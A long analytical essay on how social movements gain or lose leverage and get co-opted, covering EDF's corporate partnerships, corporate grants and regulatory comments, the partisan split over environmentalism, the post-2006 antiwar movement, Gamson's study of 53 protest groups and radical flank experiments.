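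EDF approached McDonald's in 1989, and in August 1990 they set up a joint task force on waste, with EDF paying its own costs. That November McDonald's announced it would give up the foam boxes. By the partners' own count, in EDF's *McDonald's & Environmental Defense Fund Mark 10th Anniversary Of Landmark Alliance*, the company eliminated 150,000 tons of packaging over the next decade, bought more than $3 billion worth of recycled products and cut restaurant waste by 30%. These figures do not show how much McDonald's would have done anyway.

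Gibbs's supporters said that they had forced the decision and that EDF had taken the credit. They have a good case on the foam boxes. Their campaign had been running for three years when the task force first met, and McDonald's would have had little reason to work with environmentalists if nobody had been attacking it. This looks like a radical flank effect, in which the protests made EDF's offer more attractive. But EDF probably deserves most of the credit for more routine changes, such as thinner napkins and lighter shipping packaging, because the protests had not targeted them.

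EDF also had leverage because it could withhold its support. In 2007, two private equity firms wanted to buy TXU, a Texas utility that planned a series of new coal plants, which EDF had been fighting. The buyers asked EDF to help draft the terms of the purchase and agreed to cancel eight of the plants. EDF's support was useful to them because it could otherwise have kept opposing the deal, and they could not threaten to withdraw funding because they had given it none.

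In 2009 an EDF vice president stated the group's rule without exceptions in *The power of partnerships*: "To maintain our objectivity, we accept no funding from our corporate partners." Under its current *Corporate giving policy*, EDF does not seek company donations in the United States and refuses them from companies it works with or that its American advocacy affects. EDF's *Cause marketing and fundraising requests* also lists twelve industries from which it will not take money, including cars, chemicals, mining and electric utilities.

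Abroad, EDF can accept company money after a review. It says that companies are a main source of charitable money in some countries, and that local donors may help it win acceptance from officials or even be a legal requirement. It still refuses money everywhere from fossil fuel companies and from any company that stands to gain directly from its advocacy. But outside the United States it no longer has a flat ban on gifts from partners. Its managers have to decide whether a particular gift would affect their ability to work with the company, and sometimes they will need the money.

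Neither version of the rule deals well with rich individuals. EDF's policy covers corporations and the foundations they control. The Walton Family Foundation falls outside that definition because it belongs to the heirs of Walmart's founder. It has given EDF millions of dollars while EDF has worked closely with Walmart. EDF's policy would not have covered McClendon's personal gifts to the Sierra Club either. EDF could have refused such gifts under a general conflict-of-interest clause, but only if its managers had chosen to use it. The Sierra Club's 2010 rule is stricter on this point because it names executives as well as companies.

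### Company grants and public comments

Two cases, a gas company and a hamburger chain, are too few to show what company money usually does. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) looked for a general pattern in US federal rulemaking. When a federal agency wants to make a regulation, it publishes a draft and usually gives the public 30 to 60 days to comment. It must consider the comments and publishes a discussion of them with the final rule. Officials expect companies to argue for their own profits, so they may give more weight to a charity or an environmental group that makes the same argument.

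The economists collected comments from 2003 to 2016, about 980,000 of which appeared to come from organisations. They matched these to tax records of grants by the charitable foundations of large companies. Their final sample had 892 companies, which commented on 5,438 rules, and about 11,000 nonprofits that received at least one grant and made at least one comment. Both the companies and the nonprofits sent more comments to the Environmental Protection Agency than to any other agency.

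In a given year, the chance that a particular company and nonprofit in the sample would both comment on the same rule was 0.175%. The study estimated how much higher that chance was if the company had given the nonprofit money in that year or the year before.

| What the comparison adjusts for | Increase after a grant (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The year only | 1.167 |
| The year, and how active each company and nonprofit generally is | 0.727 |
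| The year, and everything permanent about each pair | 0.133 |
| Everything permanent about each pair, and how active each side was in that year | 0.080 |

The study's main result, in the third row, is an increase of 0.133 percentage points from a base of 0.175%, a 76% rise. In the last and strictest comparison, the rise is 46%.

The nonprofits' comments also resembled their donors' comments more closely in the year of a grant or the year after. The economists scored each pair of comments by how much they shared unusual words. In those years, the score was about 6% of a standard deviation (a measure of how much scores typically vary) above the usual level for the same nonprofit and donor. This difference is small and only just statistically significant by a lenient standard.

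Companies seem to have benefited from their grants. When a company's recent grantee had commented on the same rule, the agency's published discussion was 16% of a standard deviation closer to the company's own comment than to comments from companies without such help. Agencies that regularly name the companies they are answering were also more than twice as likely to mention such a company. The result hardly changed when the economists controlled for each company's spending on lobbying the agency. They compared comments with the discussion rather than the rules because the rules are written in legal language unlike that of any comment. The study therefore shows that regulators paid attention to these companies, but not whether they wrote different rules as a result.

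### Influence or shared interests

A drug company and a cancer charity will both comment on drug rules, and the company may give the charity money simply because they care about the same disease. Such shared interests are the main difficulty in interpreting the results. The table shows that nearly nine-tenths of the raw association between grants and comments disappears once the study adjusts for everything permanent about each pair of donor and recipient, so most of the association reflects which companies give to which groups.

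To deal with this, Bertrand and colleagues compared each pair with itself over time. Suppose the drug company gave to the charity in 2008 but not in 2005 or 2012. If the two have always had the same interests, they should comment on the same rules about equally often in all three periods. If they do so more often just after the grant, permanent shared interests cannot explain the increase. The economists also found that, in their strictest comparison, grants made in the year after the comments had no association with commenting on the same rule. This suggests that companies were not just rewarding charities for comments they had already made.

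The remaining problem is that a company and a charity may share an interest for only one year. For example, an agency might propose a rule in 2008 that worries both. The company, expecting the rule, gives the charity money to hire someone to write a comment, and the charity writes what it would have wanted to say anyway. The timing would look the same as if the company had bought the comment. The economists accept that this is possible, though they think companies would have to time their donations very precisely.

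Influence may also run from the nonprofit to the company. Bank of America gave $150,000 in 2010 to the Greenlining Institute, which campaigns for poorer borrowers, and the next year both objected to a proposed rule on risky mortgages. In Chicago Booth's *Lobbying's Secret Frontier*, Greenlining replies that it considers its advocacy successful when a bank's comments resemble its own. Greenlining has an interest in saying this, but comparing the wording of the comments cannot disprove it.

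A nonprofit could use its donor's vocabulary to argue against the donor, so the economists also scored how negative each comment was. They found no link between grants and agreement in tone. That makes it unlikely that grantees were systematically attacking their donors, but it doesn't support the suspicion that companies were buying support, since grantees would then be expected to match their donors' tone more closely than other commenters did.

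The study makes a strong case that grants affect which nonprofits speak up and when, but it is much less certain that grants change what they say. Regulators should be concerned even if grants affect only who speaks and when. If ten groups have opinions about a rule and a company pays the three that agree with it to write in, the regulator hears three seemingly independent voices in the company's favour and may never hear the other seven. The economists recommend disclosing the funding so that officials can allow for it.

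Documents from individual cases show that companies do sometimes buy a group's support. The Florida branch of the NAACP received $225,000 from the utility Florida Power and Light, whose donations doubled in 2014 while it was pressing the state to weaken its energy-saving goals. The branch sent regulators comments copied from the utility's lobbying material, and the regulators cut the goals by 90%. The branch's director later said that "if we wanted the money, we had to" support the utility. In 2019 the NAACP's national office, which had once adjusted a plan of its own to suit the Garland Fund, warned branches about such offers.

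The Sierra Club's arrangement with Chesapeake would not appear in the study. The tax records cover gifts from company foundations, but not gifts from companies directly or from executives personally. The study also compares comments, so it would miss a group that keeps quiet to please a donor.

### How environmentalism became a Democratic cause

A Republican president, Richard Nixon, created the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970. Ronald Reagan, also a Republican, supported the 1987 treaty that protected the ozone layer, and the Senate approved it unanimously. Writing for AI Impacts, a research group that mostly studies the future of artificial intelligence, Jeffrey Heninger has traced what happened next.

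AI Impacts' *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan* reports that in the 1970s Democrats were about ten percentage points more likely than Republicans to say that the government spent too little on the environment. Republicans had caught up by the end of the 1980s. The gap then reopened, almost entirely because Republicans changed their minds. On similar questions that Gallup has asked since 1997, it grew from 15 points to more than 50 in 2021.

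Heninger traces the split to alliances that particular people made. Al Gore, a Democratic congressman and later senator, held hearings on climate change in the 1980s and became the best-known advocate in Congress for addressing it. In 1989 fossil fuel and manufacturing companies formed the Global Climate Coalition to oppose limits on emissions, and allied with conservative think tanks. The Sierra Club and other groups endorsed Bill Clinton and Gore in 1992. In 1993 the new administration proposed an energy tax, added many exemptions to win votes, and had to abandon it. Republicans campaigned against the tax and won the House in 1994.

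The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 widened the partisan divide on climate change. The Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that limited emissions in rich countries but not in poor ones, and Gore then helped negotiate one that did. Clinton never sent it to the Senate. Surveys before and after the argument over Kyoto found the same overall support for action on climate change, but strong Democrats had become more supportive and strong Republicans less so.

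Heninger thinks environmentalists could have prevented the split by courting rising Republicans as well as Gore. In AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, he also blames them for badly designed proposals and for adopting their allies' positions on unrelated subjects such as abortion. He says the fossil fuel companies deserve more blame, but he focuses on the activists because other movements can learn from what they did.

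### Whether the groups or the parties did more

Heninger's critics doubt that the activists had that much choice. *A review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?* says he gives hardly any evidence about what environmental groups did in the early 1990s. It argues that Clinton and Gore made most of the decisions he describes, and that the groups could not have created a Republican equivalent of Gore. The review suggests that conflict became unavoidable once governments proposed climate policies that would seriously hurt fossil fuel companies, which were powerful enough to get a party to defend them.

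Heninger's best reply is a 2021 survey of 17 rich countries, which found no significant political divide over climate change in seven of them, including France and South Korea, where politics in general is about as divided as in the United States. So climate change does not have to divide a country politically. But of the seven, only Britain has a large domestic oil and gas industry, a pattern one would expect if the review is right about the clash of interests.

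The parties' existing supporters also pushed the parties apart on the environment. LSE (2024) summarises research showing that the Democrats' allies, who were more urban and less dependent on natural resources, gained from environmental laws or at least avoided most of the costs. This made Democrats easier for green groups to persuade, and Republicans easier for the groups' opponents. *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues* (Karol, 2018) tracks the scores that the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, gives members of Congress for their votes. Between about 1970 and 2016, members sorted themselves into a green party and an anti-green one. *Red, Green, and Blue* (Karol, 2019) argues that interest groups change the parties they join and that the parties change them in return.

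Politicians seem to have shaped voters' views on climate change more than they followed them. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2021) combined nearly 200 polls with an analysis of news coverage and concluded that Republicans grew sceptical of climate science in reaction to Democratic leaders who spoke up for it. Big Think reports that the Democrats' statements came before the changes in opinion, and that changes in opinion did not predict the statements. An experiment with nearly 3,000 adults also supported the idea that people react to who is speaking. Al Gore's prominence may therefore have turned some Republicans away from the cause, but environmental groups could not have stopped him from speaking.

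The Sierra Club's first endorsement in a presidential election is one rough test of how much the groups' own choices mattered. In 1984 it endorsed the Democrat Walter Mondale against Reagan. The partisan gap among voters kept closing for the rest of the decade, although it should have widened if endorsements drove Republicans away.

In the other episode, EDF did more or less what Heninger recommends. It helped George H. W. Bush's White House design the trading system for acid rain that Congress passed in 1990 with large majorities from both parties. In 2007 it joined General Electric, Duke Energy and other companies in calling for a similar system for greenhouse gases. The House passed a bill in 2009 by 219 votes to 212, with only eight Republicans in favour, and the Senate never voted on it. EDF had kept its Republican contacts and won over some of the companies that would have had to pay,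 but it could not regain the party's support.

Neither episode is conclusive. One endorsement in 1984 may have mattered less than years of later endorsements, and Republican voters who disliked the Sierra Club would hardly have noticed EDF's meetings. The groups probably deepened the split after 2000 by giving nearly all their endorsements and campaign money to Democrats. But the parties' allies and politicians on both sides seem to have done more to start it.

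The alliance with Democrats has brought the movement large gains that are easy to reverse. In 2022 Democrats passed the biggest climate law in American history, with about $370 billion for clean energy and related programmes, without any Republican votes. Heninger's claim that partisanship makes laws harder to pass therefore needs some qualification. In July 2025 a Republican Congress ended or cut short many of the law's tax credits, although much of the money had gone to Republican districts. Environmental groups could do little to stop it because they had supported few Republicans and so had little support to withdraw. They are also close to electoral capture by the Democrats, because voters who care mainly about the climate have no other major party to turn to.

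## The US antiwar movement after the Democrats won, 2006–2010

The movement against the Iraq War lost most of its members and money within about three years of helping Democrats win Congress in 2006. Most of the people who had marched with its organisations stopped taking part, but no party, foundation or government agency took those organisations over. Environmental groups had also sided with the Democrats and lost their influence over Republicans, but they kept their members and money.

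### The movement at its height

About 2.5 million Americans protested on 15 February 2003, a month before President George W. Bush ordered the invasion of Iraq, according to Tarrow's *The Hybridization of the Party System* (2021). Reason's *How Partisanship Killed the Anti-War Movement*, a review of *Party in the Street* (2015), reports at least six demonstrations of more than 100,000 people between 2001 and 2006. *Party in the Street*, by the political scientist Michael Heaney and the sociologist Fabio Rojas, is the main book on the movement. Its chapter *Identities and Organizational Action* counts more than two thousand organisations that joined a national antiwar coalition, including the NAACP and the Sierra Club.

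The leading coalition, United for Peace and Justice (UFPJ), tried to appeal to moderates. Its more radical rival, ANSWER, often denounced American imperialism, according to Inside Higher Ed. UFPJ had paid staff and a budget of more than $1 million, small for a national campaign. The movement relied partly on Democratic donors.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2006, in large part because voters were unhappy with the war. On 27 January 2007, UFPJ brought about 100,000 people to Washington to demand that the new Congress end it. Several hundred tried to rush the Capitol, chanting "Our Congress!" Two days later, a thousand activists lobbied their representatives to join the Out of Iraq Caucus, a group of antiwar members.

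The Democrats would need the movement's volunteers and voters in 2008, and they offered it sympathetic legislators and the prospect of a president who would end the war. But the movement won no major change in policy. In May 2007 Bush vetoed a bill that tied war funding to a timetable for withdrawal, and Congress then approved the money without one. Antiwar leaders could hardly threaten to take their supporters elsewhere, because many of them were Democrats who wanted a Democratic president more than anything. John L. Lewis had faced the same problem with his miners in 1940.

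### Surveying the marchers

For *The Partisan Dynamics of Contention* (2011), Heaney and Rojas surveyed 5,398 demonstrators at 27 protests between January 2007 and December 2009. Most of the protests were in Washington, New York, Chicago and San Francisco, according to *Did Obama's election kill the antiwar movement?* (2011), a University of Michigan press release. Heaney and Rojas also interviewed 40 movement leaders and observed planning meetings and lobbying days.

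Interviewers who can choose whom to approach tend to pick people who look friendly. In the surveys Heaney and Rojas ran in 2004 and 2005, interviewers instead picked one person in the crowd as an "anchor" and approached every fifth person from there. *Selection and response bias* (Walgrave and Verhulst, 2011) lists a response rate of 89% for those surveys, against 47% for a study of the 2003 marches that relied partly on questionnaires returned by post.

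Between 36% and 54% of demonstrators at protests during the Bush years called themselves Democrats. That share fell from 37% in January 2009, when Barack Obama became president, to 19% in November, while the share who belonged to third parties rose from 16% to 34%. By October 2009 the crowds had shrunk to hundreds, according to a newspaper summary of the study (quoted in Econlib 2011).

The falling share of Democrats at protests explains less of the drop in attendance than it seems to. Suppose half the people at a rally of 100,000 are Democrats, and a protest nearly three years later draws 1,000 people, a fifth of them Democrats. Attendance has fallen from 50,000 to 200 among Democrats and from 50,000 to 800 among everyone else. The others were four times as likely to keep coming, but more than 98% of them stopped too. If they had all kept coming, the later protest would have drawn more than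 50,000 people.

Heaney called the Democrats' withdrawal "a significant explanation" for the smaller protests. Their withdrawal can explain most of the decline only if it also made other people harder to mobilize.

### Why supporters left

Heaney and Rojas think supporters felt less threatened after Bush left office. In a passage quoted by Caplan (2015) in *What's Wrong With the U.S. Peace Movement*, they note that one radical group, World Can't Wait, had used the slogan "Drive Out the Bush Regime!" but never adopted a version for Obama. In a statistical analysis, they found that Democrats with stronger anti-Republican attitudes were more likely to attend antiwar rallies.

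They put most weight on party identity. Until 2006 it was easy to be both a Democrat and an antiwar activist, since marching against the war also meant marching against a Republican president. After that, activists had to decide what to do about a Democratic Congress that paid for the war and then a Democratic president who ran it. Most had been Democrats longer than they had been activists, and the party offered other things they wanted, above all health care reform. Tarrow reports that people who had identified as Democrats since their youth were more likely to drop out of antiwar protest.

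Heaney and Rojas also blame the loss of groups that had linked the party to the movement. MoveOn, a large online campaigning organisation, shifted its main effort from the war to health care. By 2010 UFPJ had no headquarters, relied on volunteers and had less than $100,000 to spend. Smaller, more radical coalitions became prominent, and their speakers' language appealed to few people outside the most committed activists. These changes may explain how the movement lost so many people who weren't Democrats. Someone with no strong party loyalty might still oppose the war but travel to Washington only if a familiar group organised the trip.

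It is hard to tell whether supporters left because these groups had weakened or the other way round. Reason quotes the book as saying that the main coalitions worked harder to bring people out in 2007 and 2008, when interest was already falling. But the book also says that leaders stopped sponsoring lobbying days just when they had the best chance of influencing Congress. Supporters probably began to leave first, and the collapse of the coalitions then made it difficult to get anyone back. Endorsements alone were not enough to bring people out. *Identities and Grassroots Participation* (Heaney and Rojas, 2015) reports that eighteen organisations, including MoveOn and what remained of UFPJ, endorsed a march at Obama's second inauguration in January 2013, and about 150 people came.

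### Recession, casualties and the end of the war

In *Social Movements in a Polarized America*, the conclusion of their 2015 book, Heaney and Rojas accept that activists were exhausted and that the 2008–2009 financial crisis made money scarce. But they argue that a general shortage of money or energy would not explain why the losses came disproportionately from Democratic activists, organisations and funders. The timing also supports their argument, because the crowds had been shrinking for more than a year before the banks failed in September 2008. The crisis probably explains UFPJ's budget problems better than the low turnout at its marches.

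Another possibility is that people stopped protesting because fewer Americans were dying. About 900 American troops died in Iraq in 2007, a little over 300 in 2008 and about 150 in 2009. These figures fit the later part of the decline in protest well but not its beginning, since 2007 was the deadliest year of the war for American troops.

Many Democrats may also have believed that the war was ending, and in 2009 they had good reason to. Bush had signed an agreement in November 2008 to withdraw all American forces from Iraq by the end of 2011, and Obama had promised to do it in sixteen months. Caplan, an economist and a pacifist, concluded from the book that "the peace movement was not about peace". Daniel Kuehn, a reader who had marched against the invasion, replied that he and others had opposed invading and escalating, and saw no reason to protest a withdrawal. Heaney and Rojas reject the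 charge of hypocrisy. They think the Democrats who left the movement still disliked the war but trusted Obama to deal with it.

Obama did not keep his sixteen-month withdrawal promise. According to a passage from the book quoted in Bet On It's *Party in the Street and the Party in Their Heads*, he largely followed Bush's timetable, and in 2011 his officials discussed leaving about 15,000 troops in Iraq after the deadline. They dropped the idea only because Iraq would not extend the troops' legal protection. None of this revived the protests, but most American soldiers had gone home by then, so Democrats who stayed quiet may just have thought the delay unimportant.

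Afghanistan is a better test because the war there was growing, so people who had marched against American wars in general had more to object to in 2010 than in 2008. During his campaign, Obama proposed sending at most about 15,000 more troops. He sent 65,000, raising the total from roughly 35,000 to 100,000 by August 2010. In his first four years, 1,530 American service members died there, compared with 630 in Bush's eight years.

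Kuehn answered that he had always supported the Afghan war, and had opposed the Iraq war partly because it drew resources away from Afghanistan. He was probably not unusual. Tarrow describes the peace movement's response to the 2001 attack on Afghanistan as muted, so the huge crowds of 2003 must have included many people who had accepted the earlier war. But by August 2009 about seven in ten Democrats told pollsters that the war in Afghanistan had not been worth its costs, and still very few of them protested when Obama expanded it.

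Party loyalty therefore seems a strong explanation for why the movement failed to revive in 2009 and 2010. It is less clear how much of the earlier decline it explains, because opponents of the Iraq War could then see casualties falling and troops preparing to leave. Party loyalty also does not always prevent protest, since opponents of the Vietnam War marched in large numbers against Lyndon Johnson, a Democrat.

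### People the surveys could not reach

Heaney and Rojas surveyed people at protests, so they could not ask those who stayed home for their reasons. They therefore could not tell whether Democrats stayed away because they trusted Obama, had lost a job or had decided that marching was useless.

The Democratic share of marchers could also have fallen if some kept attending but were so angry with Obama that they stopped calling themselves Democrats. Interviewers would then have recorded them as independents or third-party members. This cannot account for the collapse in attendance, but it could make the difference between the decline among Democrats and the decline among everyone else look larger than it was.

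Interviews at the 2010 US Social Forum, a large gathering of left-wing activists, provide some evidence about people who cut back. Even those highly committed to movement activism were more likely to have reduced their antiwar protesting after 2008. This makes it harder to explain the result as casual marchers losing interest. Still, people who attended the forum had not given up on activism, and their reasons for cutting back may have differed from those of someone who marched twice in 2003 and never again. Interviewing the same few hundred marchers in 2007 and again in 2009, whether or not they were still protesting, would have provided much stronger evidence.

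### The Tea Party and Occupy Wall Street

Heaney and Rojas tested whether the antiwar movement should have kept further away from the Democrats by comparing it with two movements that began soon afterwards. The Tea Party, which emerged in 2009, opposed taxes, government spending and Obama's health plan. Occupy Wall Street set up protest camps in 2011 against economic inequality and the power of banks. The table uses figures from the book, as reported in Econlib (2015).

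| | Tea Party | Antiwar movement | Occupy Wall Street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activists who identified with the nearest major party | 58% | Just over 50% at the peak | 30% |
| Lobbying and elections | Both | Both | Neither |
| Primary elections | Endorsed at least 201 Republicans in 2010 | Supported a few challengers | Stayed out |
| When protest faded | After Republicans won the House in 2010 | After Democratic wins in 2006 and 2008 | Little connection with elections |

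Occupy kept the greatest distance from the parties. Its members turned away MoveOn's offers of support and, at one camp, shouted down the Green Party's Jill Stein. Heaney and Rojas think this hostility to parties drastically narrowed its potential coalition. Occupy didn't have to worry about losing supporters when Democrats won, but it had little to offer politicians or withhold from them.

Of the three movements, the Tea Party was the closest to a political party and, according to Good Authority, a political science blog, the most successful. Its protests faded sooner than the antiwar movement's had, after a single congressional victory, and Rafail and McCarthy (2023), in *The Tea Party*, describe a significant decline in its activism by 2014. But in its strongest years it had changed who held office. About three-quarters of the Republicans its groups endorsed in the 2010 primaries were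 not incumbents, so sitting members of Congress had reason to fear for their own nominations.

Loyal party members can threaten an incumbent with a primary challenge, and carry it out, without helping the other party. Antiwar Democrats did this in 2006, when Ned Lamont defeated Senator Joe Lieberman, a supporter of the war, in Connecticut's Democratic primary. Lieberman then kept his seat by running as an independent. The movement never attempted a nationwide campaign of primary challenges like the Tea Party's.

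In *Beyond the Antiwar Movement and the Democratic Party* (2015), Heaney and Rojas argue that a large overlap between a movement and a party affects both. Party leaders start to worry about primaries, but movement leaders have to satisfy followers who identify with the party, which usually means going along with the party's plans. The first effect seems to have been stronger for the Tea Party, and the second for the antiwar movement.

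Three movements are too few to show that closeness to a party causes success, and these three also differed in other ways. The Tea Party wanted lower taxes, which, Good Authority points out, gave rich people an obvious reason to fund it. Nobody stood to gain as directly from ending a war. The Tea Party also often sought to block new laws, which a party can do with one house of Congress, while the antiwar movement needed to change the policy of a president who commanded the armed forces.

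Heaney and Rojas suggest that the antiwar movement should have backed more primary challengers, found funders other than Democratic donors, and taught its supporters that they would still need to protest after a Democratic victory. They also think that the movement was unlikely from the start to have a major influence on war policy, and that working with the Democrats was still probably its best strategy.

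## Studies of many movements and models of co-optation

Famous movements like the antiwar movement, the Tea Party and Occupy make a poor sample. Historians write about campaigns that changed the country or failed in an interesting way, and pay less attention to the many that gave up quietly. Anyone who knows how a movement ended can also usually find a reason for it in the choices the movement made. Some researchers have tried to avoid these problems by sampling movements at random, running experiments or building formal models.

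### Gamson's 53 groups

For *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), William Gamson compiled a long list of organisations from histories and reference books and drew names from it at random. He kept those that had challenged an opponent in the United States between 1800 and 1945 on behalf of people who were not yet organised. He then dropped some that had left too little evidence, leaving 53. A large share were trade unions, but the sample also included the pro-Nazi German-American Bund and a cyclists' league that wanted better roads.

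Gamson measured success in two ways. A group won acceptance if its opponent came to treat it as a legitimate spokesman for the people it represented, for instance by consulting or negotiating with it. It won new advantages if those people got what the group had wanted for them, during the campaign or soon afterwards.

| | Won new advantages | Won no new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Full response: 20 groups | Co-optation: 5 groups |
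| Not accepted | Preemption: 6 groups | Collapse: 22 groups |

Co-optation in this narrow sense was rare. Of the 25 groups that won acceptance, 20 also won new advantages, compared with 6 of the 28 that did not win acceptance. This is somewhat reassuring for a movement deciding whether to accept an institution's recognition. But the unions probably account for part of the pattern, because an employer who recognises a union usually signs a contract with it. A group that lowered its demands until its opponent would grant them might also be counted as having received a full response.

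Goldstone (2004) notes that Gamson counted a move from outsider to insider as a success even without a change in policy. Giugni observed in *The outcomes of social movements* (1994) that Gamson made little use of his four outcomes after defining them. Gamson mostly analysed acceptance and new advantages separately, so the study does not explain why an opponent co-opts one group and gives another a full response, and its five co-opted groups would have been too few to show why.

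Groups with a single demand did better than groups with several. Centralised groups with formal rules did better than loose ones, and united groups did better than those that split into factions. The result on splits is hard to interpret because a failing campaign can also cause people to quarrel.

In Gamson's most disputed finding, six of the eight groups that used violence won new advantages, compared with none of the seven that suffered it without using it and 20 of the other 38. Gamson thought groups tended to fight when they were already confident, so violence may have been a sign of strength more than a cause of success. Piven and Cloward would have expected disruption to help groups succeed, but not central offices and formal rules.

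Studies of strikes disagree about whether violence helps strikers. Giugni cites a study of American labour conflicts, which concluded that violence almost always harmed the union, and one of Italian strikes between 1878 and 1903, which found that violent strikes succeeded less often than peaceful ones. A study of French strikes found the opposite.

### What the reanalyses upheld

Gamson published his data, and other sociologists soon reanalysed it. He had mostly compared two features at a time, so he could not tell whether, say, centralised groups won because they were centralised or because they also tended to have modest aims. In 1979 Steedly and Foley analysed many features together. The best predictor of success was whether a group tried to remove or replace its opponent or left it in place, as a union does when it asks an employer for higher wages. The next best predictors were the number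 of allies, the absence of factions, specific and limited goals, and a willingness to use sanctions.

Jack Goldstone made the most serious challenge in 1980. He found that neither organisation nor tactics affected success, and that the timing of success depended on broad national crises, such as wars and depressions. In 1992 Frey and colleagues repeated the analysis on three versions of the sample, one of which incorporated Goldstone's corrections. They still found that groups did better if they had no factions and did not try to displace their opponents, but they called for a model that included circumstances outside a group's control.

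The findings on displacement and factions have therefore held up best. But they are less secure than the number of studies suggests, because the studies all reused much the same small set of groups. If Goldstone is even partly right about crises, a movement's leaders may get credit for a concession that a depression or war would have produced anyway.

### Experiments on radical flanks

Another critic, Morris Zelditch, objected that Gamson had treated his groups as independent when one group's success might depend on another's. An example is the radical flank effect, a term Herbert Haines coined in 1984. Haines found that white donors gave more to moderate civil rights groups as radical ones became prominent, much as Jenkins and Eckert found with foundations. But such historical records can mislead. Radicals sometimes adopt extreme tactics because a moderate rival is already attracting public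 support, which can make it look as though the radicals caused the moderates' success.

Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing who reads about radicals. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) had 1,116 people first read about an animal rights group that either was peaceful or had blocked traffic and thrown animal blood over delivery trucks. All participants then read the same description of a second animal rights group, which held peaceful demonstrations against factory farming.

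Support for the moderate group averaged 5.25 on a seven-point scale among people who had read about the radical tactics, and 5.01 among the rest. In a similar experiment with 1,656 people and two climate groups, the averages were 73.2 and 69.3 out of 100. Both gaps are about 0.14 of a standard deviation. If you picked one person at random from each half of either experiment, the one who had read about radical tactics would be more supportive roughly 54% of the time.

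In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics cut support for the radical group from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop about four times as large as the moderates' gain. A radical aim, such as ending all use of animals for food, reduced the group's support even more and did little to raise support for the moderates. Participants' opinions on wider questions, such as eating less meat, did not change measurably.

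Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design favoured a positive result. Participants read about the groups one after the other, which made the contrast obvious, and nobody tried to persuade them that the groups were really the same, as a movement's opponents often do.

Other experiments fit this only loosely. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* describes three experiments in which tactics such as blocking traffic reduced support for the cause. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank*, found that radicals raised support for moderates in a British experiment with 485 people. In an American experiment with 455 people, the radicals themselves lost support. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) covers two studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, in which extreme tactics hurt the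 activists' image but not support for the wider movement.

### Just Stop Oil and Last Generation

In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil, which wanted the government to stop licensing new oil and gas projects, spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. The polling company YouGov surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after for Social Change Lab, which researches protest. The share who supported Friends of the Earth, an older and more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues published the results in a journal as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024).

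A radical flank effect explains perhaps a third of that rise in support for Friends of the Earth. Each extra point of awareness of Just Stop Oil went with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth on a seven-point scale. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, which would account for about 0.02 points of the 0.06-point increase in support.

A United Nations climate conference held at the same time may explain the rest, and could also have made some people take more notice of both groups. Social Change Lab replies that if the conference had driven both changes, people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil would also be expected to become more supportive of climate policies, and they did not. That is a reasonable answer, but it also means that the protests gained Friends of the Earth some goodwill without any detectable gain for the policies it wanted.

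*Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) followed the group over three years. Only 16% of the public viewed it favourably. In a smaller survey of 250 people, 83% had heard of it, but only 17 people could describe its demand accurately. Newspaper articles mentioning oil and gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 that August, shortly after a surge in coverage of the protests. Opinion moved against a ban on new licences that summer, mainly among Conservative voters, and had moved back by early 2025. Berglund and colleagues attribute the shift against the ban more to the Conservative government's arguments about energy security than to the protesters.

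A German study suggests that the effects of radical protests on moderates fade. Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, used a language model to classify 2,376 news articles and 225,121 readers' comments. They studied how coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads, affected attitudes to Fridays for Future, which organised authorised marches. Their baseline was the effect of coverage of Fridays for Future itself.

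When Last Generation had received more coverage in the previous 30 days, articles were more favourable to Fridays for Future than the baseline predicted. Comments were also more favourable in left-leaning outlets but less favourable in right-leaning ones. Over longer periods the gains disappeared, and comments in left-leaning outlets fell below the baseline. People who comment on news sites are not typical readers, but the split between left and right is a reason not to rely on averages. Simpson and colleagues found no such split between Republicans and Democrats in their experiments.

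The boost to moderates therefore looks real but small, and it may last only weeks.

### Popularity and bargaining power

None of these studies measured leverage. Someone who tells a pollster that they support Friends of the Earth has not promised to change their vote or stop buying something if the group asks. *Do Words Matter* (Testori, 2026) comes a little closer by measuring support for climate action that requires participants to give something up, and finds that this support is associated with how they judge activists. But even when someone makes such a sacrifice, an organisation does not gain control over what they do next.

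Suppose two groups each have the support of 53% of the public. One has a mailing list, and the other has 3,000 members in a parliamentary seat that the government holds by 1,000 votes. A minister has much more reason to bargain with the second group, even though a national survey would show equal support for both. Striking dockworkers may have more leverage than either group despite having less public support.

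Surveys of attitudes also don't measure how governments respond to radicals. Conservative ministers called the Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil" and cited the group to justify new laws against protest. Labour won the 2024 election and pursued a ban on new oil and gas licences. Just Stop Oil claimed victory when it ended its disruptive protests in 2025. Berglund and colleagues think it is impossible to say whether any party would have taken a different position without the protests.

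The conference paper *Strength in Weakness* argues that a weak radical wing helps moderates bargain, because an institution would rather deal with them than with the radicals. It argues that a strong radical wing damages the whole movement's credibility, and that the moderates can no longer plausibly deny responsibility for the radicals. If this is right, the radicals who most frighten an institution may also leave the moderates with less to offer it.

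### Broman's model of the intermediary

A leader who offers to calm people down has bargaining power only if they would otherwise make trouble and will listen to the leader. Broman (2021), in *Social elites, popular discontent, and the limits of cooptation*, models this bargain mathematically, with a ruler, a population that wants a different policy, and a respected local figure, such as a bishop, whose endorsement would make people more willing to obey.

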